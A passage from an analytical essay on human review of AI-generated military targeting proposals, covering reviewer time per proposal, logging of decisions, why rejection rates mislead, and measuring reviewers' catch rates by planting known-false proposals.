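The simplest way to find out whether reviewers could have judged the proposals is to divide the reviewers' total time by the number of proposals. Suppose a program makes 1,000 proposals in 24 hours and ten reviewers are always on duty. Together they work 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, so they have an average of 14.4 minutes for each proposal. If two reviewers must sign each proposal, each has an average of 7.2 minutes to review it.

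Those are upper limits. If breaks, handovers and other duties take a quarter of each shift, 14.4 minutes becomes 10.8. Proposals also don't arrive evenly. If 500 came in during four hours of heavy fighting, the ten reviewers would have only 4.8 minutes for each. Keeping ten people on duty around the clock would take about 42 people working 40 hours a week.

| Illustration | Minutes per proposal |
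|---|---|
| One signature | 14.4 |
| Two signatures on 300 proposals and one on the rest | 11.1 |
| One signature, with a quarter of each shift spent on other things | 10.8 |
| Two signatures on every proposal | 7.2 |
| One signature, with 500 proposals in four hours | 4.8 |

A commander could instead start with the time a proper check takes and work out how many proposals the team can review. If a check takes 15 minutes, each reviewer can handle four proposals an hour and the team can handle 960 a day, so the other 40 have to wait. If it takes half an hour, 520 have to wait. The rule must also specify that waiting proposals stay unapproved, because otherwise a full queue becomes a reason to approve faster.

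The drawback is that some real targets will escape while they wait, and the army may have to hire more reviewers or accept fewer attacks. It can reduce these problems by putting urgent threats first. Reviewers also need to be able to send a proposal back with a question, as well as accept or reject it. Ordering a new image might take a reviewer five minutes, even if the image doesn't arrive until the next day.

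The Patriot and *Vincennes* shootdowns support allowing more time, but no experiment on deference shows whether 15 minutes is much safer than 10. A limit makes a careful check possible, but a reviewer given 15 minutes can still accept a target after 20 seconds.

### Recording rejections and reasons

For each proposal, a log could record what the reviewer opened and for how long, the decision and the reason for it, and whether a superior overruled a refusal. Investigators could then see whether the reviewer had looked at an image or gone straight from the score to the approval. Entries on refusals would also help them judge whether reviewers can refuse a proposal in practice.

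The best evidence for requiring a reason comes from the flight experiments, in which students made fewer errors if they knew they would have to justify themselves. The record also matters afterwards, as in the Uber case, where the company couldn't demonstrate what its staff had contributed. Writing for one minute about each of 1,000 proposals a day would take almost 17 hours, or about 7% of ten reviewers' time. Reviewers may start copying the same sentence into every entry, so someone has to read a sample of the entries.

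Outsiders would be most likely to ask for the rejection rate, the share of all proposals that reviewers reject. A low rate looks like proof that they approve everything without thinking, but by itself it proves nothing. In this illustration, two teams each review 1,000 proposals and never reject a real target by mistake:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| False proposals among the 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
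| Catch rate | 90% | 9% |
| False proposals rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Rejection rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| False proposals approved | 2 | 182 |

A team that carefully reviews proposals from a good program can have the same low rejection rate as a team that barely checks proposals from a bad one. A high rate can mislead too. A reviewer who rejects one proposal in five at random seems strict but catches only 20% of the false targets and rejects 20% of the real ones.

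In the SCHUFA judgment, the court relied on the fact that banks refused almost everyone with a low score. This helped to show how strongly the score influenced the banks, which was the legal question. It didn't show whether the scores were right or whether a careful bank would have decided differently. Near-total agreement is a good reason to investigate a targeting headquarters, but to learn whether the reviewers are exercising judgement, investigators also need to know how often they agree with proposals that are wrong.

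### Planting false proposals

In real operations, it may take months to find out whether an approved building was an ammunition store, and nobody may ever find out. Trainers can avoid this problem by inserting proposals they know are false and counting how many the reviewers reject. The experiments on automation bias worked similarly, since the researchers knew when the advice was wrong. Airports also test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

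Suppose that trainers plant 60 false proposals and the reviewers reject 45 of them. The catch rate is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. With only 60 cases, though, luck could have made the result better or worse than the reviewers' usual performance. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate, 0.75, n is the number of planted errors, 60, and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. The interval is about 63% to 84%. If trainers repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. These figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes that catching one planted error doesn't affect the chance of catching another.

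If a program makes 1,000 proposals and 100 are false, the formula gives 25 approved false proposals at a catch rate of 75%, 37 at the lower end of the interval and 16 at the upper end. An army that needs a narrower interval has to plant more errors. With 180 of 240 planted errors caught, the interval would be about 69% to 80%.

Sixty errors are far too few to compare individual reviewers. If ten reviewers each got six, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 75% would catch all six about 18% of the time, and three or fewer about 17% of the time. A commander who rewarded the first result and punished the second might be mistaking chance for a difference in skill.

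An average score can also hide the most dangerous mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 60 planted errors are wrong coordinates and 20 are outdated records. Reviewers who catch all 40 of the first kind and only 5 of the second score 75% overall but miss three-quarters of the outdated records. Trainers should therefore report results for each type of error, and the planted errors should include the types that have killed people, such as a school still listed as a naval building or a phone that has passed to someone else.

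The trainers also have to count how many real targets the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but is no use to the army. The real targets in the exercise must come from cases where someone later confirmed what was in the building. Otherwise, the trainers can't be sure which rejections were mistakes.

Good planted cases take a lot of work, because analysts have to invent a whole file with believable images, messages and dates. Reviewers may learn to recognise the invented files, and they may be more alert in an exercise than at the end of a real shift. People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. If a fifth of the training cases are false but only one real proposal in fifty is, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors in the exercise than at work. Planting cases in the live queue would be more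 realistic, but a technical fault could then send an invented target to a pilot.

The method works only for questions with a known answer, and proportionality often doesn't have one. Trainers can write clear cases, such as a few old rifles under a flat where six people live, and see whether reviewers refuse the attack. Reasonable commanders would disagree about harder cases, so trainers can check only whether a reviewer considered the civilians and gave a reason that fits the facts.

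A catch rate also doesn't settle whether a person has to make the judgement at all. A second program might catch 95% of false proposals when the staff catch 75%. Sari would probably let that program do more of the verification, but the ICRC would not let it decide whether an attack was lawful. An Italian court took a similar view in 2019, after software had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. According to Biber, it held that even perfect software could never fully replace a human official's judgement. An army that accepts this view could still use the second program to warn its reviewers, as long as they also examine the targets it doesn't flag.
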